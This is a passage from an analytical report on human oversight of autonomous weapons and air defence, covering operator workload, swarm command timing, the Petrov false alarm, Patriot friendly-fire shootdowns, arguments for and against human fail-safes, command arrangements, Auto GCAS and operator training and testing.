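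The heavier load lowered accuracy in the surveillance tasks from about 81% to 77%, and the average number of items participants never opened rose from about 4 to 8. Participants with a veto left more items unopened than those who had to approve each answer. In one task, participants had to decide whether the software had correctly marked hostile tanks before they authorised a weapon. Their accuracy averaged about 76%, which was lower than if they had accepted every recommendation. Mistaken overrides could explain this, but so could requests that expired before anyone answered.

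Conflicting information can also prompt people to step in. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, showed 33 people videos of an unmanned ground vehicle with a scout drone flying ahead of it. People were more likely to take manual control when the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's, but they did not take significantly longer to decide. The vehicle was unarmed and carried supplies, so an unnecessary takeover would do little harm. An operator of several armed drones who took control at every conflict could soon have other drones waiting for attention.

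### Commands that unsettle a swarm

In a robot swarm, many simple machines coordinate by reacting to their neighbours. A command can do harm even if the operator has no other tasks. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where leaving a swarm alone for a while after a command improves its performance. The formula for vehicles per operator rests on the opposite assumption, that an unattended machine performs steadily worse.

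Let *T*(*t*) be the total time until the swarm reaches its goal if the operator waits *t* seconds before giving a command. Neglect benevolence exists if *T*(*t*) is smaller than *T*(0) for some waiting time *t*.

Suppose a swarm's speed in metres per second is always 10% of its distance in metres from the position it has been ordered to. It has just left the 0-metre mark for the 100-metre mark when the operator decides it should stop at 50 metres. An immediate command halves the remaining distance and therefore the speed, and the swarm takes about 39 seconds to get within a metre of its new goal. If the operator waits 7 seconds, the swarm has just reached the 50-metre mark, and the command holds it there. If the operator waits 20 seconds, the swarm has reached 86 metres and has to come back, which takes about 56 seconds in total. A short wait therefore gets the swarm to its new goal sooner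 than either an immediate command or a late one.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and provides an algorithm for calculating the best time for an operator to intervene. It suggests giving operators software that does this calculation, because people have a limited ability to estimate the timing themselves. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that suitable displays help.

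Walker and colleagues tested the idea with 21 people who each steered 40 simulated robots in search of hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay together. Each robot misread every new direction, often by more than 45 degrees, then reduced the error by averaging its heading with those of its neighbours. Each new command brought the errors back. The researchers also delayed communication in some sessions, which led people to wait longer between commands. In the table, higher connectivity means the robots were more closely linked.

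| Condition | Average number of commands | Connectivity | Targets found, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| 10-second delay each way | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Same delay, with a display predicting the robots' positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

Swarms that received fewer commands held together better, as the theory predicts, but they did not find more targets. People with the predictive display gave about a third fewer commands than people without a delay and found about as many targets. The experiment is good evidence that many commands were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that they reduced success at the task.

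Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013), in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, found that swarms needed some human guidance among obstacles and narrow passages, but that beyond a certain point more guidance made them perform worse.

Air defence software can also need time to settle, as the Patriot software probably did with the British Tornado.

### Tasks that reward speed and coverage

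One objection to applying this research to weapons is that most of the tasks reward people for searching an area, finding targets or working quickly. The re-planning experiments measured area searched, targets found, time spent tracking and hostile targets destroyed. An operator who spent a minute checking that a vehicle was not an ambulance would have gained nothing on these measures and might have lost points elsewhere.

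Mitchell and colleagues deducted points for destroying a target that the orders had ruled out. The design that acted unless vetoed still got the best overall score, although its operators destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. A larger penalty for those mistakes could have changed the ranking. In Clare's experiment with 30 people, operators who could give the planner only one goal at a time also did better on individual goals, such as finding new targets, but some broke the rules of engagement, for example by destroying a target without permission.

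For armed drones, evidence about changing routes and schedules should therefore guide decisions about routine flying and scheduling, not how often people may stop an attack. It supports leaving those routine tasks to the software unless the operator has information the planner lacks, partly because this leaves more time to check targets. The number of armed drones per operator should depend on how many shots may need review at once, since a figure for average workload can fail to show the queue in the four-drone example.

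The timing of a command also matters less when it is meant to prevent a wrong engagement. An operator who sees a swarm attacking a hospital should stop it at once, even if the command scatters the drones. A needless stop often does less harm with drones than in missile defence, because a drone with enough fuel can circle while the operator checks a building. It does more harm if the target is about to escape or fire, or if the drone is trying to intercept an incoming weapon.

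## What a person can know or do that the machine cannot

An operator who stops a swarm from attacking a hospital may prevent a disaster that the software could not recognise. Defenders of human control argue that such interventions justify keeping a person able to intervene even in fast engagements. They say that people know things the sensors do not detect, and that weapons make far more mistakes in conditions unlike those of their training and tests. They also argue that one fault shared by many identical weapons can do more damage than separate errors by many people, so having someone who can halt the system is worth some lost speed. Some add that a person should make certain decisions to kill even if a machine would make them more accurately.

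### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

The best-known example of human judgement correcting a machine comes from the Cold War. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. The US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that tension with the United States was high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

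A siren sounded and a display lit up with the word "LAUNCH". Over the next few minutes the system reported four more American missiles. Petrov had been instructed to report a launch to his superiors, and BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* describes him as breaching those instructions when he dismissed the warning. He and his team spent the first 15 seconds in shock, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, and he judged the alarm false less than five minutes after it began.

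Petrov doubted the warning because he expected an American first strike to use enough missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, and because he knew that the satellite system had flaws. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that the small number of missiles was his main reason, and that ground-based radar, which he trusted more, showed nothing unusual. But the radar could not have detected real missiles until minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first.

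Petrov's doubt was reasonable even without hindsight. Suppose an officer who hears the siren thinks a real attack and a false alarm equally likely. If one first strike in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few, then seeing that number lowers the chance of a real attack from 50% to about 4%. These figures are invented, and Petrov was less confident than they imply. In *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (Los Angeles Times, 2015), he said he "had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was".

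The four later alarms added little evidence of a launch, because they came from the same system as the first. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. Counting the five warnings as independent evidence would have been correlation neglect.

Petrov may not have been the last safeguard. Peace Magazine reports that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) considers it unclear how headquarters would have treated a report of a real attack. Still, Petrov used his knowledge of how wars start to reject a machine's wrong answer. A designer could have written a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

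### Why the record gives no success rate

Petrov made one correct judgement in one attempt, which is statistically compatible with any success rate from about 2.5% to 100%. His case is even weaker evidence than that range suggests, because people would be less likely to tell his story if he had been wrong. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Petrov is the kind of person people imagine when they call for a human in the loop, and contrasts him with the analyst whose AI-assisted report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

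More examples of false alarms would not show whether people can tell a real attack from a false one. In November 1979, according to the National Security Archive, someone loaded an exercise tape into an American warning computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. A press article held by the National Security Archive describes staff exposing an American false alarm by checking radar and satellite reports. The staff reached the right answer, but no real attack came during the Cold War, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would also have been right every time.

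Accident investigations bias the record in the opposite direction. Suppose a weapon proposes 100 wrong engagements and its crews stop 90 of them. Investigators examine only the ten that went ahead, and in all ten the crew failed. Anyone who relied on those reports would conclude that crews never catch a mistake, when they catch 90%. If a crew holds fire and an airliner flies on, there is usually no inquiry, and the crew may never learn what the track was. The judgement of the captain of the *Sides* is on record only because the *Vincennes* shot down the same aircraft. Crews may also wrongly veto shots at real attackers without anyone noticing, for example when the attacking drone crashes in a desert.

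### Context from outside the sensors

Scharre, then at CNAS, describes a correct decision made much faster than Petrov's. On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. An officer in the jet steered the weapon using an infrared camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed an unmistakable church and no identifiable radar.

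The officer needed nine seconds or less, but was already watching this one target closely. The decisive information came from the weapon's own camera, so software programmed to recognise and avoid churches might also have turned the weapon away. The officer's advantage was knowing that a church mattered and that headquarters could be wrong about the coordinates, even though no one had listed this situation in advance.

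Designers can give software some of the context that people use. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, automatically creates no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft. Scharre thinks it tracks those aircraft more precisely than its operators could. The operators still check that each target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. As the software receives more flight plans and friendly positions, the operator's remaining advantage is knowing things that nobody thought to include or that arrive too late to enter.

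People can also use context badly. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), cites an American drone strike on a car in Afghanistan in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected a suicide attack in that place from a car of the same make and model, and drone operators discounted signs that the people they saw were civilians. In 2015, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital partly because it had the same kind of arches as a nearby Taliban base. Arches are common in the region, so they were no evidence that the Taliban were there.

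A 1993 experiment that Heller describes is closer to air defence. Trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. Besides radar data, they had airline schedules, intercepted conversations and replies to radio warnings, the sort of outside context that supporters of human control have in mind. The officers neglected how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable their sources were, and they gave too much weight to evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. The experiment did not compare the officers with software, so they might have done better than a machine that lacked the extra information.

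### Conditions the designers did not foresee

Scharre calls autonomous systems brittle because they may outperform people in normal conditions but fail badly outside them. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the International Date Line. The date line was well known, but nobody had found the software fault in testing. The pilots got back to Hawaii by following their tanker aircraft, which they could do without understanding the fault.

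Image recognition software can fail in a similar way. In 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues tested it on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places. Leading systems' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on their usual tests. Newer models have closed much of that gap, so a weapon's designers can reduce the problem with broader training. But an enemy will look for conditions that the training missed.

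When a weapon's error rate suddenly rises, a reviewer who normally makes results worse can improve them. The stressed reviewer in the earlier example vetoes 40% of wrong engagements and 5% of right ones. A weapon might propose 950 engagements in familiar conditions, with 2% of them wrong, and 50 in unfamiliar conditions, with 40% wrong.

| When the reviewer can veto (assumed figures) | Wrong engagements stopped | Right engagements blocked |
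|---|---|---|
| In all conditions | 15.6 | 48.1 |
| Only in unfamiliar conditions | 8 | 1.5 |

When 40% of the weapon's proposals are wrong, the reviewer improves accuracy if they are more than 1.5 times as likely to veto a wrong engagement as a right one. A person might manage that even if the strange conditions confuse them too. But someone has to notice that conditions have changed. In the example, a commander who could not tell would have to use the reviewer always or never, and would choose never if vetoing a right engagement and allowing a wrong one counted as equally bad.

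### One fault in many weapons

Scharre's main argument concerns how much damage a faulty weapon can do before a person corrects it. This depends on the weapon's firepower, how fast it fires, how far it can travel and how long the correction takes. Scharre compares four ways to attack radars, two of them hypothetical, and supposes that all four use the same targeting software, which fails in the same way each time.

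| Weapon | What a person approves | How long it can fly | Wrong targets it could hit before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | One known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | A search area | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that needs approval (hypothetical) | Each radar | Perhaps many hours | One |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | A search area | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles for |

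The danger grows when armed forces deploy many identical weapons. Suppose each of 100 weapons has a 1% chance of making a wrong engagement on a given day. If the errors are independent, the weapons average one wrong engagement a day and make more than five on fewer than one day in 1,000. If a shared fault causes the errors, the average is still one a day, but all 100 weapons fail together on one day in 100. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

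Testing may not rule out such a fault. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in complex systems where one failure quickly triggers another. Even a weapon that wrongly engages only one friendly aircraft in every 10,000 it meets would do so 100 times in a million encounters.

A person who can halt the weapons limits this damage. Suppose there are 50 batteries with four missiles each, and a shared fault makes each battery fire one missile at every friendly aircraft it meets. If each battery meets one every 20 minutes, they will fire at 200 aircraft before they run out of missiles, but at only about 25 if an officer stops them all after ten minutes.

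The officer can halt the weapons without having to approve individual shots, so this power does not slow them while they work properly. Scharre still prefers approval when there is time, because it separates each engagement from the next. He compares the operator to the circuit breakers that stop trading when share prices plunge. Those circuit breakers are automatic, and a weapon could have one too, but only for faults it can detect. A Patriot battery could not detect that it had hit a friendly aircraft, and people learned this from other sources.

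According to Scharre, the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 needed a person's approval for each shot, so approval did not prevent the error. But he argues that people did keep it from turning into a long series of shootdowns. The misidentification would plausibly have happened again, since a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 the day after the Tornado was lost, and the F-16's pilot fired at the battery. However, nobody can test how many aircraft an unsupervised Patriot would have hit, and according to Hawley, the commanders' improvised standby order contributed to the second shootdown.

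People's errors are also less independent than Scharre suggests. Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same system, and American ships in the Persian Gulf in 1988 were all under orders to label any aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy. A bad order can lead many crews to make the same mistake. But some crew members may question it, as some did on the *Vincennes*, whereas copies of the same software will all respond the same way to the same data.

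### The soldier in the comparison

Heller, a professor of international law, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear. Soldiers in real combat can rarely do all this. In one study he cites, anxiety reduced experienced infantry soldiers' shooting accuracy by 20% to 40%. In another, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. Researchers who put Army Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat found that it impaired them mentally more than drunkenness does.

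This evidence gives strong reason to doubt that human soldiers will show good judgement, but it does not prove that machines will do better. The studies compare stressed or tired people with rested people, not with autonomous weapons in the same situations. Many also concern exhausted infantry, while a ship's operator may be rested and sitting at a console. Heller's claim that machines will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people is a forecast. It compares people's measured faults with the expected abilities of future weapons, just as critics often compare an ideal person with the faults of current weapons.

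In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) describes from experience how good soldiers can all be wrong at once. In August 2009, Ramos's Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

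Ramos thinks that software able to compare the reports and point out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat. He thinks someone has to judge intentions in a street full of rubble, civilians and hidden fighters, while autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or structured airspace. The Patriot and *Vincennes* shootdowns are reasons to doubt that airspace is always so structured.

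His testimony is valuable evidence of how the decision felt and what information he had. It does not measure how often people or machines are right, and it cannot establish his broader claim that AI is structurally unable to replace human judgement. If anything, the incident he describes supports Heller's argument.

Heller proposes instead that people choose the permitted targets and certify that the weapon can handle the mission before the fighting starts, when they are calmer and have more time. This avoids much of the stress, but people can certify a weapon only against conditions they think of. Oko's filter for reflected sunlight failed even though the engineers who wrote it did not face a five-minute deadline.

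### Killing as a human decision

The moral claim does not depend on who makes fewer errors. The International Committee of the Red Cross blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, held that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person.

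*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years before the article was published. A Ukrainian drone maker said that people selected the area and AI identified the targets within it. The article also says that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

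Heller would say that people decided to kill in that case, because they chose the area and the software applied rules that people had written. He points out that militaries have long used weapons without choosing each victim. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range, and artillery barrages cover an area with fire. He also rejects the argument that killing is acceptable only if the killer risks death or suffers afterwards, since bomber crews and drone pilots often do neither.

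These comparisons show an inconsistency but do not settle how to resolve it. Someone could conclude that some barrages are wrong too. The torpedo is also a poor match for the ICRC's proposal, which concerns weapons that target people. Heller concedes that nobody can refute the view that death by machine is an indignity worse than a higher risk of death by mistake. Anyone who accepts that view should still say how many extra mistaken deaths would be too many.

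The claim also requires that a person weigh the decision to kill, not just consent to it. A reviewer who simply accepts the software's answer within seconds has not done this, so the approval rule has its usual drawbacks without the moral judgement meant to justify them.

### Which claims survive a short deadline

The argument for letting a person halt the system is strongest when engagements are fast. A halt may come too late to save the first aircraft, but it can protect the next one minutes later. The order still has to come quickly, and none reached the *Gettysburg* in time. Real attackers may get through during a halt, so this power is most useful when an officer can stop one faulty battery or one type of engagement and leave the rest running.

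Outside context can help within 20 seconds only if the operator already has it, as the officer over Kosovo did. Obtaining it takes minutes. Recognising unfamiliar conditions usually takes even longer, because a single strange track may be an ordinary error. After two or three strange tracks, a commander can switch from automatic fire to requiring human approval for later engagements. This uses human flexibility better than expecting an operator to diagnose the software while a missile approaches.

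Scharre, who makes the leading argument for a human fail-safe, accepts that human help has limits. He notes that teams of people and computers once beat computers alone at chess, but in games that allowed only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and could introduce errors. He likens this to defence against a mass missile attack. On this point he agrees with those who argue for intervening less.

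The moral claim is weak when the target is an incoming missile, which has nobody on board. It is much stronger for weapons that hunt people, and human approval usually causes less delay there. Scharre observes that attackers on foot move so slowly that asking a person to authorise each engagement would add only a marginal delay. There may be no time to ask if the target is a soldier about to fire, but when a commander sends a drone to search for people over several hours, there is usually time for someone to look at the target first.

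## Command arrangements that fit the operator's limits

A commander can apply human judgement before activating a weapon, when it fires, or from a distant headquarters, and can also decide what the weapon does if nobody answers. The table compares six arrangements, several of which can be combined.

| Arrangement | What the person must know | Time needed | If nobody answers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
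| Approval of each shot | Whether this track is a threat | A full review before every deadline | No launch | Attackers get through while requests wait |
| Veto | Why this shot would be wrong | A full review, but only of doubtful shots | Launch | A wrong shot looks routine and goes ahead |
| Limits on area, time and target type | Who and what will be in the area, and how the software classifies them | Hours or days beforehand, none during the engagement | Launch inside the limits, no launch outside them | Conditions change after activation |
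| Authority at a higher headquarters | The battery's track and the wider air picture | A review plus a message each way | No launch | The link fails or the answer comes too late |
| Second independent reviewer | Something the first reviewer's sensors do not show | The slower of two reviews, or both in turn | Depends on whether both must approve or both must object | Both read the same faulty data |
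| Control that shifts with workload | Which tasks the software has taken over | A few seconds at each change | Depends on the mode at that moment | The operator loses track of the mode |

Most of the experimental evidence concerns approval, while evidence on limits set beforehand comes mainly from accidents. For example, a British Tornado matched preset Patriot criteria that nobody had narrowed for Iraq. People who set limits in advance can do so calmly and consult others, but they have to predict what will fly through the area.

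### How much time a rule should guarantee

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey ranks arrangements by whether they leave time for deliberate reasoning. In the best one, a commander knows the target area at the time of the attack, can react to changes and can call the attack off. Choosing from a computer's list of targets could also be acceptable if the person has enough time and quiet to weigh each one. Sharkey rejects giving a person only a short time to veto an attack, because hurried people overlook ambiguity and tend to believe what the computer suggests.

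The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably ordered the launch themselves, with about a minute to decide. Their mistake is therefore better evidence about human approval than about the fast veto, whose demands Sharkey blames for the Patriot shootdowns. Sharkey's ranking works well for planned strikes, but for a ship with 50 seconds to stop a missile, it rules out the veto without offering an alternative that is fast enough.

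ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon fires. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defences would be exempt. ARI says the delay is necessary for oversight but doesn't guarantee it. ARI based the figure partly on the experiment in which people reconstructed traffic scenes from short videos. It says basic awareness takes at least about three seconds and improves little after seven, but participants in that experiment were still getting better at judging speeds at 20 seconds.

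Five seconds would therefore make little difference in most cases. A crew tracking a distant aircraft already has minutes, and a crew facing a very fast missile would probably be exempt. The rule would matter most for weapons that attack people or vehicles on the ground, which could otherwise fire as soon as their software recognised a target. Even there, an operator would need far longer than five seconds to check a building or a face against another source.

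### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers can make results better or worse, depending on how their votes are combined. Suppose each one vetoes 40% of wrong engagements and 5% of right ones, like the stressed reviewer in the earlier example, and they make their mistakes independently.

| Rule for a veto | Wrong engagements stopped, of 50 | Right engagements blocked, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20 | 47.5 |
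| Either reviewer can veto | 32 | 92.6 |
| Both reviewers must veto | 8 | 2.4 |

If a wrong engagement and a missed threat are equally bad, one reviewer makes results worse, and two who can each veto make them worse still. Two who must agree on a veto improve results slightly. If a wrong engagement is ten times as bad as a missed threat, letting either of two reviewers veto gives the best result of the three arrangements. A commander could therefore let either reviewer veto near an airport and require both to agree during a mass raid.

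In practice, reviewers are seldom independent. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in a flight simulation made about as many automation bias errors as people working alone. Cymek (2018) found that people checked an automated system less when a partner was also responsible for checking it. In both cases the second person had the same information as the first.

A 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote gives better advice. It warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells the crew to get as many air units as possible on a contact that does not reply. Another aircraft has its own radar and perhaps a pilot who can see the contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A missing reply then has the same effect as a hostile identification, despite the manual's warning that the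 equipment may be faulty.

### Control that shifts with workload

Under this arrangement, a person handles tracks when there are few, and the software takes over when there are many. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) tried it with people supervising several simulated unmanned vehicles. People noticed changes on a map better with an aid that switched on only when they were performing badly than with one that was always on.

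A fixed rule for switching control to the software is easier to follow than a judgement made under attack. In the earlier example of four armed drones, the operator had time for only two reviews, so the software could take over starting with the third. The operator would know in advance when the switch would happen, and the software would not need to estimate the operator's stress.

The main danger is that the operator will be confused about which mode the weapon is in. If the operator does nothing, the weapon holds fire in approval mode but fires in automatic mode. If the number of tracks in a raid keeps changing between two and three, the mode could change several times a minute. The software should therefore stay in automatic mode until the raid has clearly ended, and the operator should have to confirm the return to approval mode.

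### Authority to fire Patriot after 2003

Patriot units serve under the operational control of the US Air Force. Before the second friendly-fire shootdown in 2003, a battery could fire without permission only in self-defence. Afterwards, as Hawley describes, Air Force controllers had to specifically authorise every shot, including those in self-defence.

The change reduced the risk of wrong engagements by making any launch less likely and by giving the decision to people who had better information about where friendly aircraft were flying. Only the second improves the ability to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

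Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this arrangement. Suppose a battery has 60 seconds between detecting a missile and the last useful moment to launch, and tracking and launching take 15 of them. A crew that decides alone has 45 seconds to do so. If the report to headquarters takes 15 seconds and the reply takes 10, the controller has 20 seconds to decide, and less if other batteries are asking at the same time. A failed radio link would use up the remaining time.

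Hawley writes that the decision essentially took Patriot out of the fight. The decision's effect on performance is unknown because no Patriot unit fired again during the campaign and, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. For the same reason, the absence of a third friendly-fire shootdown is only weak evidence that the decision helped.

Commanders could instead have divided the authority to fire by type of target. Batteries could have been required to ask controllers before firing at aircraft, because controllers can add the most information about aircraft and there is usually time to ask. Batteries could have kept permission to fire at ballistic missiles, provided that a second radar or a satellite had also detected the missile. Without that condition, a battery could again have fired at a false track.

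### A machine that overrides the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, reverses the usual roles, with the pilot flying the jet and the software briefly taking control if it predicts a crash. The software compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path meets the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

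Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to the kind of crash the system is designed to prevent. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated the count of saves in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The figures come from a developer with an interest in the product, but a save is fairly easy to verify because flight recordings show where the jet was heading.

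One rescue shows why the software needs the power to act. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn at about 5,200 metres, sending the jet into a supersonic dive. The instructor, flying nearby, twice radioed the order to recover and was making a third call when Auto GCAS pulled the jet up from about 2,700 metres. The instructor understood the danger but could only warn a pilot who was unable to respond. Earlier systems that only sounded a warning had the same weakness.

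### Keeping false activations rare

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the designers ranked their aims. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then avoid getting in the pilot's way, and only then prevent a collision. Pilots who found the system annoying could switch it off, and it would then prevent no collisions.

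To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, the researchers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The "nuisance budget" was the time between that limit and the last moment when the jet could still clear the ground. For example, if pilots typically pulled up 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, the software could act any time in those 1.5 seconds without seeming premature.

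A pilot from the Air Force squadron that tests such equipment told Jaros that the squadron had three needless activations in 1,000 flying hours. The pilot also said that early users had complained about activations during gun attacks on ground targets, which require a dive. The squadron's count cannot be compared with the 12 saves, because it covers one squadron of specialists and the saves come from the whole fleet. Still, a needless activation usually does little harm, because the pilot either loses an attack run or cancels the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick.

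Lyons and colleagues interviewed fifteen test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because it rarely gave false alarms. The pilots also liked two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before, which would offset some of the safety the system provides. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that operational F-16 pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism about it.

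### What the pilot may override

The test team first let pilots override Auto GCAS completely at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes the tester Mark Skoog as saying that an override in the wrong direction lasting only 0.3 seconds could make the jet lose hundreds of feet of height. The team therefore blocked the pilot from rolling or turning the jet during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, which helps, or switch the system off.

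Air defence designers could apply the same idea by removing partial interventions that make outcomes worse. A Patriot supervisor should be able to hold fire on one track or stop a battery, but not to put launchers in a state where an order to prepare also permits them to fire.

Auto GCAS is weaker support for letting a weapon fire by itself. Predicting a collision with the ground is easier than judging whether an aircraft is hostile, because the ground does not move or disguise itself. A needless pull-up is also reversible, unlike a missile strike on an airliner. A closer equivalent would be software that briefly blocks a launch. If a crew ordered a shot at a track climbing inside a civil air corridor, the software could hold the missile for a few seconds and display the track's height and route before letting the crew confirm the shot. Such a pause might have exposed the false report on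 the *Vincennes* that the aircraft was descending.

### Displays and mode indications

Telling operators how reliable an identification is can help them use it better. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested a simulated aid for soldiers that labelled a target "friend" if it returned a valid reply and "unknown" otherwise. Participants who knew how often an "unknown" was really hostile adjusted their reliance on the label more appropriately than those who did not. In air defence, this would mean showing the crew how many known friendly aircraft had failed to reply in the last hour. That count would also reveal a developing IFF fault.

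Raw evidence takes longer to read than a label, so the display should show it for the question the crew is most likely to get wrong. A graph of altitude over time can show whether an aircraft is climbing. A table of 20 radar measurements may contain the same information, but few people could find it in 20 seconds.

A label that keeps changing causes a different problem. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) include it in their method for finding failures between operator and machine before anyone builds the system, described in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. Suppose software labels a track hostile whenever the estimated chance that it is hostile exceeds 50%. If the estimate wavers between 48% and 52%, the label will flicker. To prevent this, designers can set the threshold at 55% for applying the label and 45% for removing it. The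 drawback is that a friendly jet whose estimate has fallen from 60% to 47% stays marked as hostile a little longer.

Sklar and Sarter (1999) found that pilots noticed unexpected mode changes in cockpit automation more often and more quickly when a device on the wrist vibrated than with only the usual visual display. For Patriot, the most useful mode indication would show what the next action will do. A message such as "Making this launcher ready will fire at track 27" would mean that a director doesn't have to remember which mode a distant battery is in.

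More alerts do not necessarily keep operators attentive. In December 2023, Tesla updated two million cars with more prominent driver-attention warnings. Kahn and colleagues report that the effect was unclear and that American regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

### Practice with errors, and crew rotation

Bahner and colleagues found that people check a machine's advice more thoroughly after training that exposes them to its failures. The Army adopted part of this approach after 2003. Patriot trainees now work through incidents like the shootdowns and learn how to query the system's classification of a track.

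Hawley reports that errors of the same kind nevertheless recurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when operators met situations they had not trained for. This suggests that crews learn to recognise errors they have practised more readily than new ones, though it does not show that practice with errors fails, because Hawley gives no counts and training time had barely increased. Instructors should therefore keep changing the faults and include exercises in which the software is right and the crew has to leave it alone.

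Mackworth's results support rotation for simple watching tasks, but rotation takes more staff time. If each half-hour watch overlaps with the next by five minutes, operators spend 35 minutes on duty for every 30 minutes of cover, or 17% more. On a ship with few qualified operators, the extra time may come out of their sleep. Longer watches with real tasks could then be better.

### Testing the operator and the weapon together

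To measure what the operator adds, testers should run the same simulated attacks with the software alone, with an operator who must approve each engagement, and with an operator who can only veto it. A different crew should take each version so that nobody sees the same attack twice. Testers should count both kinds of error and record late answers separately from deliberate refusals, because a faster display may reduce lateness but will not correct bad judgement.

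The simulation should also include the conditions under which real crews have failed. Some friendly aircraft should fail to answer IFF. Position reports should arrive several seconds late, and the radio to headquarters should sometimes be busy. The attack should come after hours of quiet in some sessions and during a shift change in others. If the crew does not fire in time, the simulated missile should hit.

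Estimating precisely what share of wrong machine decisions a crew catches requires many inserted errors. If a crew catches 30 of 50, its true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 73%. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either way takes about 370 errors. At a realistic error rate of 5%, those would be spread over about 7,400 proposed engagements.

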